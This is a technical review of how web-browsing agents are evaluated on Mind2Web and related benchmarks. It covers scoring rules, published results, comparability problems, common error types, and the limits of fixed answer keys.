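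| | Deng and colleagues | Fan and colleagues, on Mind2Web | GUI-R1's rules, on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element | Must be one of the acceptable elements | Point must fall inside a correct element | Point must be within 14% of the screen from the recorded point |
| Typed or selected value | Word overlap for operation F1; must be correct for step success | Must match exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces | Word-overlap F1 of at least 0.5 |
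| Type of operation | Must be right | Must be right | Doesn't matter |

In the invented rental example, the wrong date would pass under GUI-R1's rules because the 14% margin covers neighbouring days. This would raise step success from 3/5 to 4/5. The wrong age would still fail because "25" and "22" have no word in common.

The rules also score partly right values differently. If the recorded value is "Brooklyn Central" and the model types "Brooklyn", the F1 for the value alone is 2/3, so the answer passes under GUI-R1's rules but fails an exact match. On a real website, the shorter text might well bring up the right suggestion. An exact match can therefore be too strict for a search box, but it suits a date or an age, where a nearly correct value is wrong.

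GUI-R1's rules accept an answer that gives the right place to tap, even if the action the model chose was to declare the task finished. To check whether this affected their conclusions, Fan and colleagues also required the right type of action. With this requirement, the average gain from their method grew for all three models they tested, for example from 4.7 to 5.9 points for GUI-R1-3B.

Researchers also have to decide how to score steps that no agent could get right. Fan and colleagues count 363 such steps in Mind2Web as failures. These make up 5.7% of the total, so a perfect agent would score only about 94%. Leaving them out would raise GUI-R1-3B's score with Bel from 50.8% to about 54%.

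Counting such steps as failures lowers every score, but it treats all methods alike as long as they face the same steps. Leaving these steps out shows the model's skill on the remaining steps better, but it is misleading if research teams leave out different steps, such as those their own rankers missed.

The program that calculates a score can also depart from the published formula. Wang and colleagues found this in OmniACT, another benchmark for computer agents. Its formula counts only answers with the right sequence of actions towards the action score, but the published program also subtracted penalties for other answers, so its scores were much lower than the formula's.

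### Empty and unreadable answers

An answer of None always fails the step. Its effect on operation F1 is less obvious, because in MindAct's answer format None comes without an operation to compare with the recorded one.

The published scores suggest that steps with no operation to score count as zero. On new tasks, Flan-T5 XL had an operation F1 of 75.7%, below the 83.5% for always answering CLICK, although the two figures come from different releases of the data. When the model found the right element, its operation was right about 94% of the time (52.0 / 55.1), so its F1 on the other steps could have averaged only about 53%. Many of those steps probably had no operation to score, because the model had rejected every candidate or the ranker had left out the target. A model trained on this dataset is unlikely to choose the wrong operation often enough to explain such a low score.

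If so, operation F1 partly measures how often a system with a None option picks any element, and such a system is at a disadvantage against a screenshot agent that always gives an operation.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, may score None differently. Its documentation requires an operation "unless None of the above is the answer", which could mean that None is the correct answer on steps where the right element isn't among the options. If Inspect gives credit for None on those steps, its element accuracy will be somewhat higher than under the original rule, which never gives credit for None.

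The program also has to handle answers it can't read, such as a reply without a letter. For each step, Inspect's version records the score, element accuracy, operation F1 and status of the answer, so a user can at least separate unreadable answers from wrong ones. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes the general options. The scoring program can return a verdict, in which case the answer counts in the total, or mark the answer as unscored, in which case the framework leaves it out. Suppose a model answers 100 steps, gets 50 right and gives 10 unreadable replies. Its score is 50% if the unreadable replies count as wrong and 56% if they don't count.

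GPT-4o mini's difficulty with the answer format in Inspect also seems to have lowered its operation F1, which was 31.3% on new tasks. Always answering CLICK would score over 80%, so poor choices alone can hardly explain the result. The model probably often left out the operation, wrote it in a form that the program couldn't read, or chose None.

Other scoring programs give some credit for malformed answers. GUI-R1's program could not extract an action from 17% to 43% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's greedy answers, depending on the test set. Often the model had copied part of the prompt's template instead of filling it in. The program still scored any point or text it could find, and Fan and colleagues report that it counted 486 of 2,345 such answers as correct. When they replaced each malformed answer with the first well-formed one among the model's samples, average step success over the six test sets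 rose from 46.7% to 50.4%.

On ScreenSpot, which tests locating single elements, Wang and colleagues treated any answer without readable coordinates as a click at the centre of the screen. These answers stay in the total and almost always count as misses. Over 95% of answers had readable coordinates, so the rule made little difference to the results.

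## What scores models have reached and when they can be compared

In 2023, the best fine-tuned model in the original Mind2Web tests got 52% of steps right on new tasks and 39% on new websites. In a comparison Gan and colleagues published in October 2026, the highest scores were 60% and 55%. That comparison included no frontier models from 2025 or 2026, so it may understate progress. Researchers also test under different conditions, which can change a score by more than ten points.

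### The 2023 results

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL on the 1,009 training tasks. The model's step success rate was 52.0% on new tasks, 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% on new domains. GPT-4, given three worked examples in its prompt instead of this training, scored 36.2%, 30.1% and 26.4%. GPT-3.5 scored 17.4%, 16.2% and 18.6%.

To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4 on only 50 tasks per split. If a model's step success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error for 50 tasks is

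1.96 × 25 / √50 ≈ 7 points

so GPT-4's lower score on new domains than on new websites could be due to chance. GPT-4 also chose from ten candidates, while the other models had 50.

On new domains, GPT-4 was 5 points behind Flan-T5 XL in element accuracy but 13 points behind in step success. When GPT-4 chose the right element, it also got the operation and its value right about 71% of the time (26.4 / 37.1), compared with 94% for Flan-T5 XL. Part of GPT-4's deficit in step success therefore came from errors in the operation or its value, rather than from choosing the wrong element.

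The fine-tuned models did about equally well on new websites and new domains. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from differences in website design rather than unfamiliar subjects. GPT-3.5, which was not trained on any of these sites, did no better on new tasks than on new domains, so the fine-tuned models' advantage on new tasks probably comes from training on the same websites.

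### The same models in other tests

AgentBench gives each model one web-browsing score, based on 177 tasks. GPT-4 came first with a step success rate of 29%, followed by text-davinci-003 with 26% and the first version of Claude with 25%. GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B both scored 20%, and the average of all 27 models was 11.6%. Nearly all the scores are whole percentages, so differences of a point or two mean little.

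Claude 2 scored 0% in this environment, although it came second in AgentBench overall. Dolly 12B, which scored zero in four of the other environments, got 9%. Claude 2 most likely scored 0% because of a problem with the format of its answers. Liu and colleagues report that 8.4% of all runs in this environment ended because a model gave an action outside the permitted set.

The developer of the Inspect version tried to reproduce the original results on new tasks.

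| Model | Step success | Task success | Element accuracy | Operation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 4.52% | 56.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6% | 2.26% | 30.5% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4% | 1.13% | 42.9% | 31.3% |

The task success rates match exactly eight, four and two tasks out of 177, the number in the cleaned Cross-Task split. The developer therefore seems to have run the whole split, whereas Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 tasks from the larger 2023 release.

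The run reproduced the order of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 better than it reproduced their 2023 scores. GPT-4's element accuracy was 15 points higher than in 2023, which is outside the margin of error for 50 tasks, while its step success was 5.5 points higher, which is within it. GPT-3.5 similarly gained 10 points in element accuracy but only 2 in step success. Something in the set-up, such as the cleaned data or a different treatment of None, probably made elements easier to get right.

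Inspect's documentation gives two different defaults for the split, so anyone repeating the test should name the split explicitly. The parameter list gives the new-domain split as the default, and it is more likely to be up to date because it appears to be generated from the code.

### What raised scores afterwards

One early improvement came from HTML-T5-XL, a model pretrained on HTML and then fine-tuned on Mind2Web. Its step success rate was 57.8% on new tasks, 42.9% on new websites and 48.3% on new domains. Shen and colleagues group it with methods that, like MindAct, choose from a ranker's candidates. It beat Flan-T5 XL by 4 to 9 points, with the largest lead on new domains. Pretraining is the obvious explanation, although the two systems may differ in other ways.

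Shen and colleagues trained ScribeAgent on recordings from Scribe, a browser extension that turns a person's actions on a website into a step-by-step guide. Two months of recordings came to about six billion tokens from more than 250 domains, including Salesforce, Notion and Amazon, with an average of 11 steps per task. They fine-tuned two existing models on this data, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

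At each step, ScribeAgent receives the goal, the page's address, the shortened HTML and the earlier actions. It then writes a description of the next action, the operation, the element's number and the element's HTML tag. To shorten the HTML, a program removes scripts and styling, and also any attribute value for which

number of characters / number of tokens < 2

The program keeps a word such as "destination" because it takes few tokens for its length, and removes a random string such as "x7Gq2k" because it takes nearly one token per character.

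Even so, many pages were too long to fit in the model's input. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the target was missing from the input on a quarter of the steps in the researchers' own test set. In an early experiment, doubling the limit raised the 32-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy from 33.0% to 36.2%, but lowered its accuracy on steps where the target was present from 43.5% to 41.7%. Longer candidate lists likewise include the target more often but make it harder to pick out.

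On the same test set, the smaller ScribeAgent model's accuracy rose steadily with more training data, from 29.3% with one billion tokens to 35.0% with six billion. GPT-4o scored 15.2%, but the comparison favoured ScribeAgent because its training data came from the same source as the test.

Mind2Web is a fairer test of ScribeAgent because neither of its models was trained on it. With the ranked candidates substituted for its own answers, the larger model scored 51.2%, 51.3% and 51.2% on the three splits. These nearly identical scores support the view that the splits are about equally hard for a model that wasn't trained on the websites in the training set. Shen and colleagues call this result zero-shot, meaning without training on the benchmark, but the ranker was trained on Mind2Web's training set.

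Despite these step scores, the larger model completed none of the tasks in the new-task or new-domain tests. It tends to click a text box before typing in it, but the correct action in the answer key is to type immediately, so a task that involves typing is likely to include at least one failed step.

Making better use of earlier tasks also raised scores without changing the model. With Synapse, which puts recordings of earlier tasks into the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 30.6% on new tasks, compared with 17.4% in the original test. Agent Workflow Memory instead extracts reusable routines from earlier tasks. With this method, GPT-4 scored 45.1% on new tasks when the routines came from the training set and 43.6% when they were built up during the test.

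*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes a more recent system of this kind, which stores each routine as a notebook that mixes written instructions with program code. The system turns a step into code after enough successful runs, and returns to the written instructions if a check shows that the code no longer fits the page. On Mind2Web, its step success rate was 45.0% on new tasks, 7 points below Flan-T5 XL. On the other two splits it reached 38.1% and 39.7%, about the same as Flan-T5 XL. But it completed 53.7% of tasks on the working websites of another benchmark, so a modest score on Mind2Web doesn't rule out a useful agent.

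El Hattami and colleagues state that they reran all the methods under the same conditions, but nine of the twelve scores they give for Agent Workflow Memory are identical to those Shen and colleagues listed for it with GPT-4 in 2024. A new run would be very unlikely to match so many scores to a tenth of a point. If El Hattami and colleagues copied the earlier scores, part of SKILL.nb's lead over Agent Workflow Memory could come from a difference in model or test procedure.

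Reinforcement learning also raised Prune4Web's scores. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on annotated steps, then rewarded it for correctly formatted answers, for sub-tasks that led the filter to keep the target, and for a correct final action. Each reward was scored separately as 1 or 0, so the model could earn credit for a useful sub-task even if the last stage failed. On new tasks, step success rose from 46.5% to 52.4% for the version that uses one model for every role, and from 37.9% to 42.2% for the version with separate models.

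### The standing in 2025 and 2026

Aguvis 7B, described in a 2024 paper, locates elements on the screenshot and has the highest scores in Gan and colleagues' table, with 60.4% on new tasks, 54.6% on new websites and 56.6% on new domains. Gan and colleagues' own best combination of models scored 50.1%, 48.8% and 46.4%. In November 2026, Bel brought GUI-R1-7B to an average of 53.5% over the three splits, compared with 57.2% for Aguvis 7B.

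Most of this last difference could come from how the researchers count missing targets. If Fan and colleagues left out the 5.7% of steps that no agent could get right, GUI-R1-7B's average would rise to about 57%.

None of these comparisons includes a multiple-choice score for the frontier models of late 2026. Gan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to produce training demonstrations for WebArena and to judge some of the answers there, but they give no Mind2Web score for it. GPT-4 is an old model, so its 41.7% doesn't show what current models can do. A current model might score much higher, but it can't choose correctly on the steps where the ranker leaves out the target, which is about one in nine.

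Even a score for a named model can be misleading. GPT-4o has at least three published step success rates on new websites:

- 3.9% in the table by Zhang and colleagues, where it picked the right element on only 5.7% of steps;
- 36.8% when it described the target in words and a smaller model located it, in the test by Wang and colleagues;
- 49.9% as part of the SeeAct agent, in the test by Verma and colleagues.

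The 46-point range is far too large to come from small updates to GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also list a result for GPT-4o paired with UGround, a model that locates a described element on the screen. Together they found the right element in 46.0% of steps on new websites. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how each system turns the action GPT-4o proposes into a specific page element.

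Small open models can now do part of the task without special training. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B reached 33.8% element accuracy on new tasks and 28.8% "action accuracy". It did worst on travel tasks and best on shopping tasks. It completed 9.5% of tasks, nearly twice the share Flan-T5 XL completed, even though Flan-T5 XL had a much higher step success rate. The two completion rates are probably defined differently.

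### Exposure to the public data

Anyone can download Mind2Web, and Inspect's documentation links to a copy on Hugging Face. A model whose training data includes such a copy may have learned the test tasks and their recorded actions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can't have had this advantage in the original tests, because Deng and colleagues ran them before releasing the dataset. With later models, a high score doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it.

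Fan and colleagues describe an overlap of this kind in AndroidControl, a benchmark of phone tasks. They wanted to compare Bel with other methods, including ICM-r2, a model that judges proposed actions. ICM-r2's training data included some of AndroidControl's test instructions, so they compared it with Bel only on other benchmarks.

Exposure is likely to raise scores, so it is mainly a concern for the highest ones. One way to test for it would be to change a detail in a task. In the Brooklyn example from the first section, the saved calendar probably also has a button for April 10. If the task were changed to a rental starting April 10 and the model still clicked April 9, it would probably be repeating the recorded answer.

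Training on Mind2Web's official training set is legitimate, and Gan and colleagues included about 7,300 steps from it in their training data. But that set includes the websites in the new-task split, so the scores of a model trained on it are a better guide to how it would do on an unfamiliar booking site when they come from the other two splits.

### Which results can be compared

Papers that copy scores from other papers often omit the test conditions. The GPT-4 scores in Zhang and colleagues' table are the same as those Zheng and colleagues obtained on samples of 30 tasks per split, but they appear beside results from full splits. Shen and colleagues' table mistakenly lists GPT-3.5's scores on new domains as GPT-4's, so it gives GPT-4's step success as 18.6% instead of 26.4%. However, Shen and colleagues left out AutoWebGLM, another web agent, because its developers had used a different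 and possibly easier test procedure.

The next table shows how much some of these conditions can matter.

| Condition | Example | Step success |
|---|---|---|
| How the system identifies the element | ScribeAgent's own answer, or the ranked candidate that contains it | 35.6% or 51.2% on new tasks |
| Help in the prompt and form of the answer | GPT-3.5 with MindAct, or with Synapse | 17.4% or 30.6% on new tasks |
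| Release of the data | Flan-T5 XL on the 2023 release, or on the cleaned release | 38.9% or 41.1% on new websites |
| Steps whose target can't be shown | Gan and colleagues' larger model with these steps left out, or counted as failures | 50.4% or 49.3% on new tasks |

Comparing scores from different releases of the dataset can reverse a ranking. On new tasks in the cleaned release, Prune4Web scored 52.4%, below Flan-T5 XL's 53.5%. Flan-T5 XL scored 52.0% on the 2023 release, so using that score instead would put Prune4Web slightly ahead.

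Guaranteeing that the target is on the list may help less than expected. In Zhang and colleagues' test with supplied sub-tasks, GPT-4o's filter left out the target on 14.4% of steps, but always including it raised accuracy only from 80.65% to 82.83%. The targets that a filter misses are probably also hard for the model to recognise.

The first four rows of the final table are the most comparable because they come from the full splits of the 2023 release and use a ranker's candidates. GPT-4's row differs in the number of tasks and the number of candidates. The remaining rows use the cleaned release, but the systems chose from different sets of options, so gaps of a few points between them are weak evidence of which model is better.

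| System | New tasks | New websites | New domains | Training | What it chose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct with Flan-T5 XL, 2023 | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% | Fine-tuned on Mind2Web | 50 candidates |
| HTML-T5-XL, 2023 | 57.8% | 42.9% | 48.3% | Fine-tuned on Mind2Web | Ranked candidates |
| ScribeAgent 32B, 2024 | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.2% | Other web tasks; ranker trained on Mind2Web | Ranked candidates, substituted for its own answer |
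| MindAct with GPT-3.5, 2023 | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% | Three examples in the prompt | 50 candidates |
| MindAct with GPT-4, 2023 | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% | Three examples in the prompt | 10 candidates; 50 tasks per split |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V, 2024 | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% | Prompted | 50 candidates and a screenshot |
| Aguvis 7B, 2024 | 60.4% | 54.6% | 56.6% | Trained to locate things on screens | Any point on the screen |
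| Prune4Web 3B, 2025 | 52.4% | 44.9% | 46.1% | Fine-tuned on Mind2Web | 20 candidates |
| Gan and colleagues' 8B model with decision heads, 2026 | 49.2% | 46.3% | 45.7% | Fine-tuned on web data including Mind2Web | Up to 64 boxes, with the target guaranteed where it could be shown |
| GUI-R1-3B with Bel, 2026 | 52.8% | 49.5% | 50.1% | Trained on screen actions | Nine of its own answers, on a window cut to include the target |

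## Which steps agents get wrong and which are wrongly marked wrong

A failing step score doesn't show whether the agent chose a bad action or a sensible one that isn't in the answer key. Several research teams have read through failed steps to find out, but they studied different systems, so their findings can't be combined into one list of causes with a percentage for each.

### Errors on a rental form

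Suppose a user wants to rent a car in Brooklyn from April 9 to April 15. The agent has entered the location, and the next recorded action is to click the "Pickup" box, which opens a calendar. This step can go wrong at several points.

| Source of the error | Example |
|---|---|
| Filtering | The ranker leaves out the "Pickup" box |
| Rejecting all the options | The model answers None because no option completes the rental |
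| An element around the target | The model picks the panel that holds both date boxes |
| An element like the target | The model picks the "Return" box |
| A field that is already full | The model types "Brooklyn" into the location box again |
| The value | At a later step, the model finds the menu for the pick-up time but selects 10 pm instead of 10 am |
| The form of the answer | The model describes the right box but gives no letter or number for it |

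MindAct's ranker loses the target on 11% to 15% of steps. The other errors arise after that.

### Rejecting every option

In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 picked an acceptable element on only 20.3% of steps on new tasks. It often chose None, apparently because it couldn't finish the task on the current page, which Deng and colleagues concede is partly true. No single page of a rental site lets a user enter a city, compare the cars and book one. GPT-3.5 seems to have judged each option by whether it would complete the rental rather than advance it.

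Mind2Web doesn't report how often GPT-3.5 answered None, rejecting every candidate element, but the published scores put an upper limit on it. If a None answer earns zero for operation F1, as those scores suggest, then an F1 of 56.6% means that GPT-3.5 ended with None on at most 43.4% of steps. It missed the right element on 79.7% of steps, so it picked a wrong element on at least 36%, although in some of these cases it may first have rejected the group containing the right one. Overuse of None was a large part of the problem, but fixing that would not have made GPT-3.5 a good web agent.

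### Containers and look-alikes

Most targets on a web page sit inside a larger element, such as a panel, a table row or a form. Gan and colleagues tried scoring each numbered box by how much of the model's attention fell inside it. This fails when a larger candidate encloses the target, because the larger box always receives at least as much attention. A larger candidate enclosed the target on 82% of the Mind2Web test steps, even after they had removed unrelated containers that covered more than a quarter of the window.

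One way to keep large boxes from having an advantage is to find the point with the most attention and take the smallest candidate that contains it. Another is to average the attention over each box, as the decision heads do. Gan and colleagues compared the two on new tasks and found that averaging got 37.3% of steps right, while the smallest-candidate rule got 35.3%.

The 82% is the share of steps on which this mistake was possible, not an error rate. On some of those steps the larger candidate may also have been acceptable, because Mind2Web accepts certain equivalent elements. Models also make the opposite mistake, as ScribeAgent did when it named elements nested inside the recorded one.

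Elements that resemble the target can do more harm, because the agent may not notice that anything is wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from WebSTEP, the paper's benchmark of ten purpose-built websites. Fara, a small agent from Microsoft Research, had to filter a list of software projects by the programming language TypeScript and star the one with the most copies. It clicked the word "TypeScript" in one project's description instead of the entry in the filter menu. The list stayed unfiltered, but Fara sorted it, starred the top project and declared the task finished. The same mistake on a rental site would be to click "Automatic" in one car's description instead of ticking the filter for automatic cars.

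### Full fields, wrong values and unreadable answers

An agent that types into a field it has already filled wastes a step at best. There is little evidence on how often this happens. The closest example in WebSTEP is a shopping task in which Fara had to find two products. After adding the first to the cart, it searched for "Apple Deluxe MobilSamsung Essential Pot Set" and got no results. It had most likely typed the second name into a search box that still contained the first. Fara recovered and completed the task, but took 13 actions when nine would have been enough.

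Snapshot evaluation can't detect when a model types into a box that already contains text, because a model that answers TYPE with the right text gets full credit either way. Gaps in the action history may also lead a model to fill a field twice, for example when the website has already filled in a date.

Agents seem to enter wrong values less often than they choose wrong elements. The text Steward produced for fields matched the recorded text 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the split. Gan and colleagues tested the decision heads of their smaller model on held-out steps from several web datasets. The heads chose the right type of action on 92.0% of steps, the right text or menu entry on 86.1% and the right box on 74.6%.

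Malformed answers are harder to count because researchers use "invalid" loosely. Tang and Shin attribute six of Steward's 18 failures on live websites to the language model not returning a valid sequence. Their list of failed tasks suggests that these six were three attempts to click search icons that could not be clicked, two problems with typed text and one failed double-check. If so, none was malformed in the narrow sense of being unreadable. The clearest evidence of unreadable answers comes from small models such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

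### Clicking, typing and selecting

Gan and colleagues also broke down their results by operation. The table shows step success for their four-billion-parameter model when it generated every action and when the decision heads handled the steps where their confidence was at least 0.5.

| Operation | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 48.5% → 48.6% | 45.8% → 46.0% | 48.5% → 47.7% |
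| Type | 36.1% → 45.2% | 24.2% → 33.3% | 22.6% → 28.9% |
| Select | 32.2% → 36.2% | 14.8% → 39.8% | 33.7% → 33.0% |

The 14.8% success rate for selecting on new websites is based on only 72 steps, so it is weak evidence that selecting is unusually hard. Over all three splits, the model succeeded on about 27% of the 226 select steps and 25% of the 830 typing steps, so the two are about equally difficult for it. It succeeded on 48% of click steps, roughly twice as often.

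Most failed steps are clicks because most steps are clicks. On new websites, clicks make up 80% of steps and about 73% of failed steps. An agent that made no mistakes when typing or selecting options would still fail more than 40% of all steps on these sites.

The model has trouble selecting menu entries partly because its prompt puts the entries from every menu on the page in one list, without stating which menu each belongs to. On a rental form with a pick-up time and a return time, "10:00 AM" would appear in both menus. The model has to match entries to menus and then copy the right text, whereas the decision heads choose a menu first and then score only its entries. On new websites, this added about 18 successful select steps, more than half of the heads' total gain there. It added none on new domains, so a few websites with many menus may account for much of the improvement.

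The prompt's list also stops after 24 lines. A menu of half-hourly times has 48 entries, and an illustration of Deng and colleagues' recording tool shows a menu of car makes with 78. Some correct entries were therefore probably missing from the prompt.

The heads' ability to leave the wording to the model is important for typing. When the heads had to act on every step without the model's help, their success rate for typing on new websites was only 17.5%, lower than the model's.

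### Why calendars and drop-down menus are difficult

A built-in drop-down menu takes one SELECT step, but a custom one takes two clicks, one to open it and one to choose an entry. A calendar can take three steps or more: opening it, moving to the right month and clicking the day. If each click succeeds 48% of the time and errors are independent, a two-click menu succeeds

0.48 × 0.48 ≈ 23%

of the time. This is close to the 27% for a single SELECT, so a custom menu may be no easier than a built-in one, even though every step in it is a click.

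A calendar also has many nearly identical elements. One that shows April and May side by side has 61 days, with every number from 1 to 30 appearing twice. If the HTML of a day contains only "15", the model must find the month in a heading elsewhere on the page. The United Airlines page in the Brooklyn task is easier because each button's label contains the full date. On other sites, a screenshot may be the easiest way to tell the two 15ths apart.

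Opening a calendar or menu can change the page without loading a new one. A person who sees a calendar appear knows the next step is to pick a day. Deng and colleagues point out that a menu appearing after a click could be a significant clue to the next step, but MindAct can't use that clue without the page from before the click.

These explanations are inferred from how such elements work. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Gan and colleagues report a separate score for calendar steps, so it is unclear how much of the error on booking forms comes from those steps.

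### Unfamiliar websites

Deng and colleagues report that step success was, on average, over ten points higher on new tasks than on new websites and domains. This figure describes the models they fine-tuned, whose gap averaged about 12 points. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included, the average gap is about nine points.

One reason they give for thinking that site design matters more than subject is that tasks in different domains share common operations. A pretrained model may already know from common sense how to break a task such as renting a car into parts, but it doesn't know how a particular site arranges those parts.

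Later results allow a better test of whether unfamiliar subjects are the main difficulty. If they were, new domains, where both the site and the subject are new, should be harder than new websites. The table shows how many points each system gained or lost relative to its score on new tasks. OmniParser is a program that finds the elements in a screenshot, and Qwen3-VL 8B is the larger of the two models that Gan and colleagues trained, here without decision heads.

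| System | Trained on Mind2Web | New tasks | Change on new websites | Change on new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | Yes | 52.0% | −13.1 | −12.4 |
| HTML-T5-XL | Yes | 57.8% | −14.9 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes, as 3% of its web data | 49.3% | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | Only the ranker | 40.2% | −7.8 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4V with OmniParser | No | 39.4% | −2.9 | +2.6 |
| ScribeAgent 32B, own answers | No | 35.6% | −3.1 | +1.7 |

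Every system did better on new domains than on new websites, which supports the inference. But the systems in the last three rows, whose main models had no training on Mind2Web, did better by 4 to 6 points, while Flan-T5 XL did better by only 0.7. No split is more familiar than another to the untrained systems, so the pages in the new-domain split are probably somewhat easier. Unfamiliar subjects may therefore have lowered Flan-T5 XL's score by a few points, which the easier pages offset. Unfamiliar sites still seem to have lowered its score more, since it lost 13 points on new websites and the untrained systems lost 3 to 8.

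The results by operation also suggest that subject matter has a small effect. The four-billion-parameter model clicked equally well on new tasks and new domains, but its success at typing fell from 36.1% on new tasks to 22.6% on new domains. Perhaps search wording is harder to predict in an unfamiliar domain, while buttons work much the same everywhere.

The gap has shrunk for models with broader training. Qwen3-VL 8B, which learned mostly from other datasets, lost only about 4 points on unfamiliar sites, similar to systems that never trained on Mind2Web. The test conditions differ too much to attribute the smaller gap to training data alone, but a 13-point loss no longer looks unavoidable for web agents.

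### Right actions that score zero

An agent can fail steps merely by filling in a form in a different order from the demonstrator, a problem that Shen and colleagues also point out for flight bookings. A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a form has four fields that the agent can fill in any order, and a flawless agent picks one of the remaining fields at random each time. Snapshot evaluation supplies the recorded history, so the agent's chance of matching the key is 1/4 at the first field, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Its step success is

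(1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) / 4 ≈ 52%

and it matches all four steps only once in 24 attempts, or about 4% of the time. Real agents lose much less than this, because both they and the demonstrators tend to fill in a form from top to bottom. Still, an agent could get every field right and score no better than Flan-T5 XL.

Tang and Shin call it "an incorrect assumption" that each task has one correct sequence. In one example, Steward had to find a cheap hotel in New York City and clicked a link labelled "Hotels in New York City". The recorded action was a click on "Hotels", so the step was marked wrong. They report that Steward fairly often made choices like this one, and fairly often chose an element just above or below the recorded one in the page's tree, but they give no count. Partly for this reason, they also ran 30 tasks on live websites and judged every action by hand.

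### Rescoring ScribeAgent

Shen and colleagues tried to measure how many of ScribeAgent's failures were unfair. Besides nested elements and the model's habit of clicking a text box before typing, they had found a third common type. The model sometimes chose a different element with the same function, such as the number of the next page instead of the "next" button. They made three changes:

- They accepted the children and grandchildren of an acceptable element.
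- When the model wrote its own answer, they also accepted any element with the same tag and the same text as the recorded one.
- If the model clicked a text field, they converted the click into typing before comparing it with the key.

The table shows the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model, writing its own answers, before and after these changes.

| | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
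|---|---|---|---|
| Element accuracy | 38.0% → 58.0% | 34.1% → 67.3% | 39.4% → 62.0% |
| Step success | 35.6% → 52.0% | 32.5% → 59.8% | 37.3% → 52.9% |
| Task success | 0% → 5.7% | 0% → 11.8% | 0% → 10.8% |

They summarise the gain as an average of 8% in task success and element accuracy, but their figures support this only for task success. When the models wrote their own answers, task success rose by an average of 7.9 points across both model sizes, while element accuracy rose by 20 to 33 points. When a program substituted ranked candidates for the model's answers, element accuracy rose by less than one point, probably because the substitution had already corrected most of the nested elements.

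The new scores imply that between a quarter and two fifths of the larger model's failed steps were acceptable, which is probably too high. The revised rule would accept either of two elements with the same tag and text, even if they do different things, like the identical "Select" buttons for two differently priced trucks. Converting clicks into typing can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. For example, the demonstrator in the Brooklyn recording clicked the "Pickup" text box to open the calendar and never typed in it.

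ScribeAgent did worst on new websites under the original scoring rules, but under the revised rules it scored about seven points higher there than on any other split. Some of the apparent weakness on unfamiliar websites may therefore come from the scoring. None of the changes deals with the order of the fields, so a model that chose the date before the destination would still be marked wrong.

### The case for a fixed key

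A fixed answer key makes a test repeatable and easy to score, because once the model has answered, a program only has to compare two actions. It also gives feedback on every step, whereas a check at the end of a task gives one result for perhaps ten decisions. Gan and colleagues stored the model's and the heads' answers for each test step, so they could calculate results for seven confidence thresholds from a single run. On a live website, each threshold would have needed its own run, because one different click leads to different pages.

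Mistakes in the answer key also matter less when researchers compare two versions of the same system. The models with and without decision heads received the same prompts and boxes, so a wrong label would usually affect both.

The answer key is less suitable for comparing systems with different habits. A model trained on Mind2Web learns to type without clicking first, while ScribeAgent learned from its own data to click before typing. On new tasks, ScribeAgent's original step score was 16 points below Flan-T5 XL's, and its revised score, under looser rules, was equal to it. The second comparison is unfair to Flan-T5 XL, which nobody rescored under those rules, but it shows that the choice of rules can affect scores as much as the choice of model.

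### Comparing attempts at the same state

WebSTEP gives feedback on individual steps without requiring a fixed sequence. Chung and colleagues built each of its ten websites around a model of the site's possible states. A state includes the open page, the active filters and the facts the agent has been shown about each item. When the agent clicks, the program updates the state and redraws the page from it. The program therefore recognises when two attempts reach the same state through different clicks. Success depends on the final state, so the agent may fill in a form in any order.

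In one of the 1,800 tasks, the agent has to book the cheapest Chicago cabin with a pool for three guests from April 15 to 19. The shortest solution has seven actions: search for Chicago, filter for cabins, filter for pools, sort by price, open the right listing, enter the dates and guests, and confirm. Each task has exactly one right item, and many have distractors that differ from it only in a detail shown on their own pages.

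To find where a failed attempt went wrong, Chung and colleagues compare it with a successful attempt at the same task and look for the last state that both passed through. For example, if both agents reach a list of Chicago cabins with pools, but the successful one then sorts by price while the other opens the first listing, the attempts diverge at that list. The failed agent may also have taken the final action too early, or kept browsing when it could have finished.

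Every agent's most common first wrong step was opening an item's page, which made up 33% to 79% of first wrong steps. For GUI-Owl, a small agent from Alibaba, 31% were setting a filter. When agents finished too early, they had usually skipped opening an item or moving to another page. The three small agents had skipped a search in 10% to 16% of these cases, compared with 1% to 3% for the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

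The point where two attempts diverge isn't always the cause of the failure. Opening the wrong cabin does no harm if the agent reads the page and goes back, and some of WebSTEP's reference solutions open one or two distractors first. The method gives a good place to start looking, but someone still has to check whether the agent could have recovered.

WebSTEP also gives direct evidence that an agent can succeed without following the reference path. On its shopping site, the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI used a filter in only 21% of the tasks whose reference solution included one, yet they completed 83% and 79% of all tasks on the site. GUI-Owl used a filter in 85% of those tasks but completed only 13% of all tasks. An answer key that required the filter would have favoured GUI-Owl, the weaker agent, on that step.

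The results for the accommodation site separate finding the right listing from completing the task.

| Agent | Found the right listing | Completed the task after finding it | Completed the task overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 93.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7% | 96.4% | 88.3% |
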